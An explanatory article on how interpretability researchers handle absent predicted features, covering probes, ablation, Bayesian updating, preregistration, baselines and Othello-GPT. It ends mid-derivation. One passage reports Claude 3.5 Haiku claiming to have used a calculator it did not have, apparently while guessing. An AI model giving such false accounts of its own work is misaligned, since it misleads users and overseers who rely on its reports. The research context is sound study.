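# How interpretability researchers test causal hypotheses when predicted features are absent

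## Causal hypotheses about networks and the features they predict

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by studying the numbers inside it while it runs. Developers design the training process but not the internal workings it produces, so researchers have to reconstruct those afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can take the network apart first and then ask what each part does, or they can start with a concept the network might plausibly use and look for the part that corresponds to it.

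A researcher who starts with a concept guesses the steps a network takes to do a task, infers that some intermediate result must exist inside it, and looks for that result. If the researcher doesn't find it, the guess may be wrong. Wrong guesses are to be expected, because people tend to imagine the steps a person would take, and networks often take others. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that rely more on the texture of an elephant's hide than on its shape. But the search can also fail because of the researcher's tools or the way the network stores information.

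### What happens inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *Activations* are the numbers that these parts produce for a particular input. They change with every prompt, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

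Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to the vector already at that position, so that the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention heads have made their addition. (The formula, from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leaves out a rescaling step.) Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, but the layers exchange information only through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another removes it. At the end of the stack the network turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

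If an early layer computes that Dallas is in Texas and a late layer uses that result, the information must pass through the residual stream somewhere in between. This makes the stream a convenient place to look for intermediate results. Finding them is still difficult, because the stream can have tens of thousands of unlabeled dimensions in a large model.

### Features, directions and superposition

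A *feature* is a property that the network represents internally: that the text concerns Texas, say, or that it is in French. Researchers usually suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. On this *linear representation hypothesis*, the activation vector for an input $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions $\phi_i$,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

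and the projection $\phi_i^\top h(x)$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) gives an approximate reading of how strongly feature $i$ is active. Adding more of $\phi_i$ to the activations should push the network's behaviour the corresponding way. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, on which every concept has such a direction, from a weak one, on which only some do. They report wide support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

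Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks represented only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but represented more when each feature was rarely active.

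Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Five directions spread evenly over a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its neighbours. A threshold that cuts off small readings removes this interference, provided that few features are active at once. That large language models work this way remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

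The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says it can mean, among other things, a linear direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a component of a *circuit*, which is the subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws a distinction that is more useful here, between a representation's content, which is what it stands for, and its vehicle, which is the internal state that represents that content. A researcher who predicts a Texas feature is predicting a content, and still has to guess which internal state is its vehicle.

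Barez and colleagues also include influence on behaviour in their definition of a feature. That makes an unused feature a contradiction in terms, but researchers need to be able to talk about unused features. The weaker sense, a property that the network represents whether or not anything depends on it, includes them.

### The instruments

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for a representation of Texas, a researcher collects prompts about cities inside and outside Texas, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. High accuracy on new prompts means that the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups.

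A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each entry is active, $D(z)$ is the reconstruction, and the second term penalises activity so that most entries stay at zero. One dictionary entry is a *latent*. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, and it may or may not match a feature of the network.

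A *transcoder* uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, and so describes what the layer does to its input. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to several later layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model.

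In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation during a run and measure the effect on the output. *Ablation* replaces the activation with zero, an average, or its value on some other input. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. An *interchange intervention* is a patch that tests a specific hypothesis. It sets one of the hypothesis's variables to the value it has on the other input, and the researcher predicts the new output beforehand.

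### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes correctly with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas before answering. In the terminology of *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Dallas is the source entity, Texas the bridge entity and Austin the target entity. The network might derive the bridge entity, which the prompt never mentions, or it might have memorised the completion from similar sentences in training.

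A *causal hypothesis* is a claim that certain internal variables, connected in a certain way, produce a behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the standard form. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and for each variable a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the variables it depends on. To intervene on a variable is to replace its mechanism with a constant. For the Dallas prompt the two candidates are:

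```
Two-step:   City  →  State  →  Capital
Direct:     City  →  Capital
```

The two-step model uses one function to map Dallas to Texas and another to map Texas to Austin, while the direct model uses a single function to map Dallas to Austin, as a lookup table would. The two models give the same answer for every city the network gets right, so collecting more correct answers can't distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories, algorithms that fit the task but have no connection to the network's internals, and either model could be one.

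Their predictions about the inside of the network do differ.

| What the researcher checks | Two-step model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a Texas feature? | There must be one, somewhere between the word "Dallas" and the answer | None needed, though there may be one anyway |
| Replace Texas with California, leave Dallas alone | The answer becomes Sacramento | The answer stays Austin |
| Remove Texas | The network loses its reason to prefer Austin | The answer stays Austin |

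In the top row, finding a Texas feature fits both hypotheses, because a network that answers by lookup may still represent that Dallas is in Texas, a fact useful for plenty of other text. The feature's real absence would count against only the two-step hypothesis. A lookup network that has the feature gives another diagram, a fork, with arrows from City to State and from City to Capital but none from State to Capital. The swap is the sharper test because it checks whether the arrow from State to Capital exists.

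The swap can distinguish between the hypotheses only if it changes the state and nothing else. A natural way to get a California value is to run the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. But copying the whole residual stream at the city's position transfers Oakland as well as California, so the direct model also predicts Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppressed only the Texas latents and activated the California ones. *MicroLens* (2026) reuses the prompt and the swap on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model.

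A network can also use both routes at once and add their contributions to the same score. The swap should then shift probability from Austin towards Sacramento by an amount that depends on how much each route contributes.

### Not found, not present, not used

If a researcher expects a Texas feature and reports that it is missing, the report can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. *Not found* means that the probe or dictionary did not detect the feature. *Not present* means that the network does not represent Texas. *Not used* means that the network represents Texas, but its answer does not depend on that representation.

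A researcher might train a probe on a network that does go from Dallas through Texas to Austin, using an early layer at the last word of the prompt. If Texas has so far appeared only at the position of the word "Dallas", the probe fails to find it, even though the network represents and uses it. The probe gives the same result on a network that answers by pure lookup and never represents the state. In the forked network, the probe succeeds with high accuracy, but replacing the Texas feature with California's leaves the answer at Austin.

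Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They looked for latents that represented the planned rhyme word and were active before the line began, and found them in about half of the poems. They suggest that in the other poems the transcoder may lack latents for the rhyme words, or the model may not always plan, but they do not choose between these explanations.

Researchers also need to define what counts as "present". Dallas lies in only one state, so in a sense the information "Texas" is there as soon as the network has read the word "Dallas", and a powerful enough classifier could extract it by learning a table of cities. If that counted as representing Texas, the two-step and direct models would no longer make different predictions about whether Texas is represented. Researchers usually require that "Texas" be available in a form that later layers could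 use without working it out again. They commonly use a linear direction as a stand-in for such a form, though this convention is debatable. A claim of absence should also name the layers and positions it covers, since a feature may be missing at one and present at the next.

Neuroscientists have long distinguished between information that is present in the brain and information the brain uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Elazar and colleagues made the corresponding argument for networks in 2021. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that a probe's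 accuracy shows that a property can be extracted from a representation, but is not evidence for or against the network using that property.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer, using trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper takes this as support for the reading "present but not used". However, the result shows only that the right answer was present but did not determine the output. It might have had some influence that a competing signal outweighed, and testing this would require intervening on the right answer's representation.

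### Four readings of an absence

A researcher who expected to find a Texas feature, but finds no sign of it or finds that removing it has no effect, can interpret the result in four ways.

The network may encode Texas in another way, such as across several directions, along a curve, or in a form that no linear readout can detect. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of object, whether neuron, direction or circuit, as a hypothesis. They give the example of the prefrontal cortex, where researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively to one of a task's variables and could still decode those variables from the remaining neurons. A search for selective neurons alone would have missed that information.

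The direction may also exist but go undetected because the probe was trained on too few examples or at the wrong layer, or because the sparse autoencoder has no latent for Texas.

Even when a search finds the predicted feature, a backup may hide its role during ablation. If a researcher ablates the Texas feature and the answer stays Austin, the feature appears to have no effect. But Hu and colleagues note that after attention heads are ablated, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The Texas feature may therefore have contributed to the answer before it was ablated.

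Or the hypothesis is wrong, and the network goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas at all.

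## What a missing feature does and does not refute

The two-step model of the Dallas prompt doesn't, by itself, predict that a probe will find Texas. It implies only that the network represents Texas somewhere between the word "Dallas" and the answer. A researcher who expects the probe to succeed is also assuming that the network stores Texas in a form the probe can read, that it does so at the layer and position under study, and that the probe works. With $H$ for the hypothesis and $E$, $L$ and $I$ for the assumptions about encoding, location and instrument, the prediction is

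$$H \wedge E \wedge L \wedge I \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the probe finds Texas}$$

If the probe finds nothing, at least one of the four is false, but the result doesn't show which one. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued for it in physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general in 1951.

A hypothesis should sometimes survive a failed search. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orchid that Darwin came across in 1862, with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He inferred that Madagascar must have an insect with a tongue to match. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later, so the earlier failure to find it had not meant that it was absent. But the same patience would have protected a false prediction equally well.

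### Testing the assumptions one at a time

The way out is to run follow-up tests that each vary one assumption and hold the others fixed.

| Assumption | How it could fail for Texas | Follow-up that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The network stores Texas along a curve, or in some other form that a linear probe can't read | Train a more flexible probe on the same activations |
| Location | Texas appears only at the word "Dallas", or only in later layers | Train the same probe at every layer and position |
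| Instrument | The probe had too few examples to learn from | Run a *positive control*: use the same probe, with as many examples, on a property that the researcher knows is there |
| No backup (for ablations) | Other components make up for the loss | Ablate the suspected backup as well |

All of these tests rest on assumptions. A flexible probe may itself compute Texas from the network's representation of Dallas, and success in a positive control on an easy property is weak evidence that the test would detect a hard one. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind each common method. Someone who ablates what a probe has found assumes that the network represents the property in a few neurons or a small subspace, that the ablation removes all of it, and that the change in behaviour is due only to its removal.

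Researchers are sometimes right to blame the method when a predicted feature is missing. Biderman's team predicted in 2023 that language models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Their first experiments suggested that order made no difference, but later studies with refined methods confirmed the prediction. But a researcher who keeps changing the method until the feature turns up will eventually get a positive result, so that result is not evidence. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) therefore allows researchers to revise a method only on development data and to run each finished method once on a held-out test set.

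### How much a failed search should lower confidence

The Duhem–Quine thesis makes a failed search inconclusive, not worthless. How much it is worth depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the researcher's confidence, before the search, that the feature is present. Let $s$ be the detection rate, the probability that the instrument reports the feature if it is there, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports the feature if it isn't. There are two ways to find nothing. The feature is present and the instrument misses it, with probability $(1-s)p$, or the feature is absent and the instrument correctly stays silent, with probability $(1-f)(1-p)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the feature is present after all is

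$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Suppose the researcher starts out 70 per cent confident and the instrument raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

| Detection rate $s$ | Confidence after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |

If the detection rate is one half, a researcher who fails to find the feature should still think it more likely present than absent, but at a rate of 0.95, the same result is strong evidence of absence.

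In the top row the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the search is worthless. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses a technique that has come close to this, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after they reset all the network's weights to random values. A method that produces the same map for a trained network and a random one can't provide evidence about what the network learned.

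In the formula, $s$ is roughly the chance that all the listed assumptions hold. If the encoding, location and instrument assumptions are each 80 per cent likely, and independent, the detection rate is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. Searching every layer and position removes the need to assume a location, which raises the rate to 0.64. If this second search also fails, confidence is about 0.47. Searching more places also gives more chances of a false alarm, which this calculation leaves out. Repeating a search helps less if the repeats can miss the feature for the same reason. Two independent failed searches with $s = 0.5$ bring confidence down to 0.39, but if the encoding is curved, two linear probes will both miss it, and the second failure adds no evidence.

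If the hypothesis requires the feature, and the instrument detects the feature equally well whichever hypothesis is true, then failing to find the feature lowers confidence in both the hypothesis and the feature by the same proportion. A researcher who gave the two-step model even odds should lower its probability to about 0.08 after an instrument with $s = 0.95$ finds no Texas feature, and raise the probability of the direct model accordingly.

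Researchers seldom know $s$ unless they measure it on features known to be present. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if researchers used Anthropic's current methods to look for dangerous reasoning in a model and found none, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous, since the methods might well have missed it. They also reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share isn't a detection rate, but an instrument with $s = 0.25$ would lower the credence of the researcher in the table only from 0.70 to 0.65. When Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have worked out the cosine of 23423 with a calculator, which it didn't have, they found no trace of a real calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out a calculation their method didn't capture.

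### Predicting what a feature does

"We should find the feature" can be a poor prediction even when the detection rate is high. Leavitt and Morcos criticize interpretability researchers for relying on intuition and vivid pictures, and show how to strengthen a claim in steps. They use the example of feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing.

- *Very weak*: such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. "Foundation" is so vague that no result could count against the claim.
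- *Weak*: if selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. This can fail, but such neurons might exist by chance, or exist without mattering.
- *Average*: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- *Strong*: ablating neurons selective for curves, say, should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies instead on directions spread across many neurons, ablating those directions should do more damage.

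"We should find a Texas feature" is a weak prediction because finding the feature would show little, though not finding it can still count heavily against the hypothesis. To make the prediction stronger, researchers can name a rival hypothesis and state which result would favour it.

Both of the better versions rely on ablation, whose limits Leavitt and Morcos had already encountered. Image classifiers contain class-selective neurons, which respond far more to one class of image than to the others. Ablation studies gave conflicting evidence on the natural assumption that these neurons help the network tell the classes apart. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the removed neurons and hidden their role. Ablation also shows only the effect of removing neurons from a trained network, not whether the network needed to learn them.

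Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They measured the selectivity of each unit (a feature map, which plays the part of a neuron in these networks) as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average response to its favourite class, $\mu_{-max}$ its average response to all the others, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to every class gets 0, and a unit that responds to only one gets 1. They then added the network's mean selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ to the quantity that training minimises:

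$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. If networks need class-selective units, penalising selectivity should lower accuracy. Accuracy should rise if the units are harmful and stay the same if they are a by-product. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network and image set | Cut in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
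|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3-fold | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2 per cent |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5 per cent |

Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest setting, and accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at $\alpha = 5$.

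The penalty might have moved selectivity into combinations of units instead of removing it, which is the "encoded in another form" reading. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most class-selective combination of units. The selectivity they could recover this way also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the lost selectivity had not just moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed.

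The experiment refutes the claim that these networks need much class selectivity in single units to classify well. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has, because a network trained under a penalty may have learned a different solution. It also covers only convolutional networks that classify images, as Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge.

A trained network may contain features it doesn't need because they were useful earlier in training. Ranadive and colleagues, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), followed a ResNet-50 network through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell quickly in the earlier layers over the next three to five. Biderman and colleagues read the study as showing that class-selective neurons are "a vestigial remnant of early training".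 They also say that Leavitt and Morcos found these neurons to damage performance, which is too strong, because reducing selectivity raised accuracy in only one of the three networks. But the explanation from training is plausible, so finding a feature in a trained network wouldn't show that the network still needs it.

### Fixing the verdict in advance

When a probe reaches 62 per cent accuracy and guessing would give 50, researchers' expectations can determine whether they see a faint trace of the feature or noise. Preregistration removes that freedom by requiring them to write down their predictions, and the thresholds for judging them, before they see the data.

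Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, a preprint of a workshop paper, did this for a rule that a small language model learned and then lost. After a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because", the model should prefer "she" to "he". On held-out test items its accuracy was 94 per cent by training step 925 and near zero by step 3,500, although the evidence for the rule was still in the training text. Li and Sreedhar predicted when models would keep such rules and what would happen inside them when a rule was lost. To follow the inside they tracked a margin, the average over test prompts $x$ of

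$$\log p(\textit{she} \mid x) - \log p(\textit{he} \mid x)$$

which is positive while the model favours the rule.

They gave every prediction one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 22 | When every "she" that supported the rule became "he" in the training text, the rule died in all three runs |
| Failed | 12 | Every run on web text was supposed to end below 50 per cent accuracy, but one ended at 77 |
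| Unscoreable | 8 | With fewer pronouns reversed, the rule died as predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities |

"Unscoreable" is the most important verdict for missing features, because it stops a broken test from counting as a refutation. Li and Sreedhar had set two conditions for scoring an experiment. First, the measuring instrument had to work, so they discarded the margin for any run in which it never reached 0.5, the point at which "she" is about 1.6 times as probable as "he". One of the three main web runs failed this check, so it couldn't test their prediction that the margin would cross zero just as the behaviour collapsed. Second, an edit to the training text had to leave unrelated abilities intact. The example in the table failed this condition and would otherwise have counted as a success.

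They also named, for seven groups of predictions, a result that would count against the group's main claim. Two of the seven occurred.

Li and Sreedhar's theory of how much evidence a rule needs to survive made two ranking predictions, and both failed. They then discovered that their program for counting evidence had registered no girls' names at all in the web text. They could have blamed the program for the failures, but they reported the fault and still counted both predictions as failed.

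The totals are not a success rate for the theory, since many of the predictions concern the same rule and the same runs. The interventions also used models of only 11.5 million parameters, and Li and Sreedhar have yet to look at the runs they set aside for replication. Preregistration prevents researchers from deciding afterwards which failures to explain away, but it does not raise an instrument's detection rate. Partial versions offer some of the same protection. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, did not formally preregister their hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they labeled and grouped their latents before measuring the interventions' effects.

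### Proposals for stating assumptions and falsifiers

Preregistration protects only against the doubts that researchers think to write down. Lin and Liu want papers to list their doubts in public. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a cause are expected to state the *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the data would support that cause and not some other. Under their proposal, an interpretability paper would

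1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. for each core assumption, test it, work out what would change if it were wrong, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

To show the need, they examined ten hand-picked papers and found no such section in any, though six discussed their assumptions in part. They then had two people code thirty papers and again found none, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts very rarely reveal whether the body of a paper contains such a section, so the thirty papers add little to the evidence from the ten.

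Lin and Liu consider the objection that such sections would turn into boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should distinguish real disclosures from empty ones. That may be optimistic, because their own two coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and requirement 4 can be met with a sentence and no experiment. A list also can't include assumptions nobody has thought of yet. Still, even a dull list would show whether researchers had looked for a missing Texas feature at one layer or at all of them.

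Eftekharizadeh asks for an experiment where Lin and Liu would accept a sentence. Any positive result must beat a control that copies the procedure but removes the identity of the variable under test:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on variable $C$, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control. In the test case, a sentence attributed a wrong answer to an expert, and the question was whether a model used that cue again when it explained its answer. In the most promising result, editing the direction that carried the cue had a clear effect, larger than editing a random direction with matching geometry. But editing a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded that the model's use of the cue was "not established".

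Under this standard, a negative result can show only that a claim is "not established", because the model might use the cue by a route that nobody tested. Researchers can use the standard to expose bad evidence for the claim that the model uses the cue, but no experiment can count against the claim itself. "Not established" is the right verdict when nobody knows the detection rate. Once researchers have measured that rate and found it high, a negative result should lower their confidence in the claim by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

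In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues set the most demanding standard, that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge current causal methods only weakly to moderately falsifiable, because intervening on one feature often changes several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several different features can seem to control the same behaviour. A falsifiable claim, they argue, needs a stable causal unit with predictable effects. But networks may not be built from such units, in which case the standard would reject true descriptions of a messy mechanism along with false ones. Biderman and colleagues point to a possible answer in work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits across training and model sizes and found that the overall mechanisms stayed consistent while the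 individual components that carried them out kept changing. If that holds more widely, a researcher could predict that the network represents Texas as an intermediate step without predicting which neurons represent it, and the disappearance of one "Texas neuron" would not refute the hypothesis.

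## When a probe does not find the feature

A probe always produces a score, so researchers have to decide which scores count as not finding the feature. In the best-known dispute about this, over a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe was right about 75 per cent of the time but had learned almost nothing about the colours of the discs. To interpret a score, researchers need a floor, the score a probe could get without the feature, and a ceiling, the best score any probe could get.

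### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector $x$, computes one weighted sum per possible value of the property, and converts the sums into probabilities:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Training adjusts only $W$, and the network's own weights stay fixed. A nonlinear probe is usually a small network with one hidden layer,

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

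where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With that extra step the probe can, for instance, respond when exactly one of two properties holds, which no single weighted sum can do.

A nonlinear probe can detect features encoded in more ways than a linear probe can, but it also has more capacity to compute a feature that the model does not represent.

### Three floors

The simplest baseline after guessing is the same probe trained on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so a probe can recover some properties from them. If the probe does no better on the trained network, training the network hasn't made the property easier for the probe to recover.

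Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a floor that measures how much a probe can learn by itself. In their *control task*, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and then relabels the whole text accordingly. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, "river" might become an adverb wherever it occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

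$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

Low selectivity is weak evidence that a feature is missing, because the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on a random network and found that accuracy dropped substantially. A network that keeps words easy to tell apart makes random labels easier to memorise, which lowers selectivity even if the feature is there. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the best possible model for a control task simply memorises the labels and guesses the most common one for unfamiliar words. They also object that a control task gives "love"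 the same label everywhere, although the real task has to separate the noun from the verb. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead score a probe by description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations. They argue that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

For the third baseline, a researcher trains a classifier without using the network. The classifier gets only simple facts about the input, such as the letters in a place name, and the researcher measures how well it predicts the property.

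### Headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines an input-only floor with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's result becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe that only matches the floor scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For continuous quantities, Garg replaces accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains.

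The ceiling matters because a property can become harder to read even when the network hasn't changed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which requires weighting each study by its precision. He then probed for the studies' total precision. The probe's score fell sharply on a new kind of data, as if the network had lost the feature.

| | Original data | New data |
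|---|---|---|
| Probe score ($R^2$) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The new data contained less information about the quantity, and the network recovered about the same share of it as before. If the highest probe score the data allowed had fallen to the baseline, no probe result could have been evidence for or against the feature.

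The same problem arises when a classifier can do almost as well from the text alone. Garg revisited probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words and letters of the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent, so we can't tell from the probes whether the model represents its user.

Both reference points can be wrong. A better classifier might raise the floor, which would lower $U$. Researchers who can't estimate the ceiling often have to set it at 1. If the true ceiling is lower, they understate what the probe recovered and may wrongly report that the feature is missing. The second problem doesn't arise in the board game Othello, because the moves determine the board exactly and the ceiling is therefore 1.

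### The missing colours in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "C4", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

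To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. A natural hypothesis was that the network computes the state of the board and derives legal moves from it. If so, it should have a feature for every square, and they looked for these features with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty.

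The linear probes' error was at least 20 per cent at every layer, only a few points lower than on a random network. Nonlinear probes had an error as low as 1.7 per cent, but on a random network they were hardly better than linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

They also tested whether the network uses this representation. Starting from a real position, they picked one square and changed the activations $x$ in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the opposite colour there:

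$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise undid it. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, against 2.68 without the edit. It averaged 0.06 errors on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, against 2.59 without the edit.

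These edits are good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but they provide no evidence that the representation is nonlinear, because following a nonlinear probe's gradient can also move activations along a linear code.

### Colour is ownership times a sign

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels. Its linear probe distinguished the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), rather than black from white, and the probe's error fell to 0.4 per cent.

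| Source | Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear, random network | Black, white, empty | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear, random network | Black, white, empty | 25.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
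| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

Some algebra explains the pattern. For an occupied square, let $c$ be $+1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Let $o$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s_t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. Then

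$$c = s_t \cdot o$$
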